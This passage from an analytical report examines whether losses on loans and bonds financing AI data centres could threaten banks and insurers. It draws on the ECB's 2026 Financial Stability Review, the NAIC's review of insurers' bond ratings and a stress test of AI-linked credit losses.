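The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November, treats AI as a serious risk to markets but not mainly as a risk to banks. In the foreword, Vice-President Boris Vujčić wrote that banks had no material exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their strong links with other financial firms. He also said banks had plenty of cash, healthy profits and "sizeable capital headroom", meaning more capital than the rules require.

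Lagarde wrote in her letter that euro-area institutions still held little AI-related debt, so a shock would probably reach them through falling share prices and panic in other markets. A pension fund, for example, could lose heavily on technology shares even if every data centre kept paying its lenders.

This is consistent with the European banker's complaint that lending capacity was running out, since a bank can reach its own limit long before its loans threaten its survival. The ECB discussed reviewing data-centre lending, which suggests that it did not consider the overall figures sufficient.

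Unlike the Bank of England, the ECB wanted banks to keep their extra capital. *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported this position on 2 December, along with the ECB's view that weaknesses were more pronounced outside banking. *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that safeguards for non-banks were also less developed. Banks that sell data-centre loans to funds are therefore moving the risk to the part of the financial system that worried the ECB more.

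### The review of insurers' bond ratings

Insurers are among the main buyers of the bonds that repay construction lenders, so their regulators can affect how easily banks get out of these loans. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates the state regulators. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' data-centre investments and the ratings on them.

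Many of these bonds have investment-grade ratings even though the buildings are unfinished. Most of the ratings are private, but insurers must file them with the NAIC. A person familiar with the review said it would cover tenants' finances, the exit clauses in their leases and builders' records of delays and cost overruns. The NAIC confirmed only that its valuation office reviews many kinds of investment, "including data centres", as part of its ongoing work.

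A bond's rating affects how much capital an insurer must hold against it. Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own assessment by more than three notches, or steps on the rating scale. It could override a BBB+ rating on a bond it thought deserved BB, which is four notches lower. An insurer holding $100m of that bond might then need $4.5m of capital instead of $1.5m, even though the borrower hadn't missed a payment and the bond paid the same interest.

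An insurer that feared such a decision might ask for a higher yield or avoid unfinished projects. Banks would then have to hold construction loans for longer. The review could help in the long run if it persuaded insurers that the ratings it left in place were sound. Lucas, writing in June, did not report that the NAIC had overridden any data-centre rating.

### Why the losses could stay contained

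Banks have two main protections if many projects fail. Other investors usually lose money first, and the banks have capital to cover the remaining losses. Suppose a data centre costs $5bn, funded by $1bn of equity from the developer, $500m of junior debt and $3.5bn of bank loans. If the project fails and the building sells for $3bn, 40% less than it cost, the developer and the junior lenders lose everything. The banks lose $500m, or about 14% of their loans.

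In Stefan Hepp's stress test for Chicago Booth, AI-linked shares lose $10tn to $14tn in value, but lasting credit losses reach at most $140bn. The Chicago Fed's averages imply that large American banks have very roughly $1.7tn of Tier 1 capital in total. Even if those banks bore the whole $140bn, they would lose about 8% of that capital. Banks with large unsold loans could lose a much larger share of theirs.

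Hepp also notes that many lenders to AI projects don't depend heavily on short-term funding, so they are less likely than the banks of 2008 to need cash within days. Losses could emerge slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations. But Hepp's estimate of losses will become outdated as the debt grows. If the debt doubled and the same share of it went bad, the upper end of the estimate would be $280bn.

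### Lost lending room and unpaid loans

By early December 2026 there was good evidence that banks had less room to lend, such as Crédit Agricole's sector limit, and some evidence of losses on loan sales, such as HSBC's in New Mexico. A bank can face both problems even when the borrower pays every instalment on time.

There was much less evidence of defaults. Bloomberg's October article mentions no data-centre loan whose borrower had stopped paying. In the Chicago Fed's study, the share of loans to AI-related industries that were at least 90 days overdue, or that banks no longer expected to collect in full, was similar to that for the banks' other lending. For industrial property, the category that includes most data centres, the share was 1.6% in the third quarter of 2025, among the lowest for any type of property. But the researchers could not observe data-centre loans separately in regulators'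 data.

A good payment record is weak evidence that a loan is safe before the data centre opens, because the borrower may be paying interest out of the loan itself. Many of the loans signed in 2025 will face a harder test around 2028, when the project company has to start paying from rent and persuade new investors to refinance the debt.
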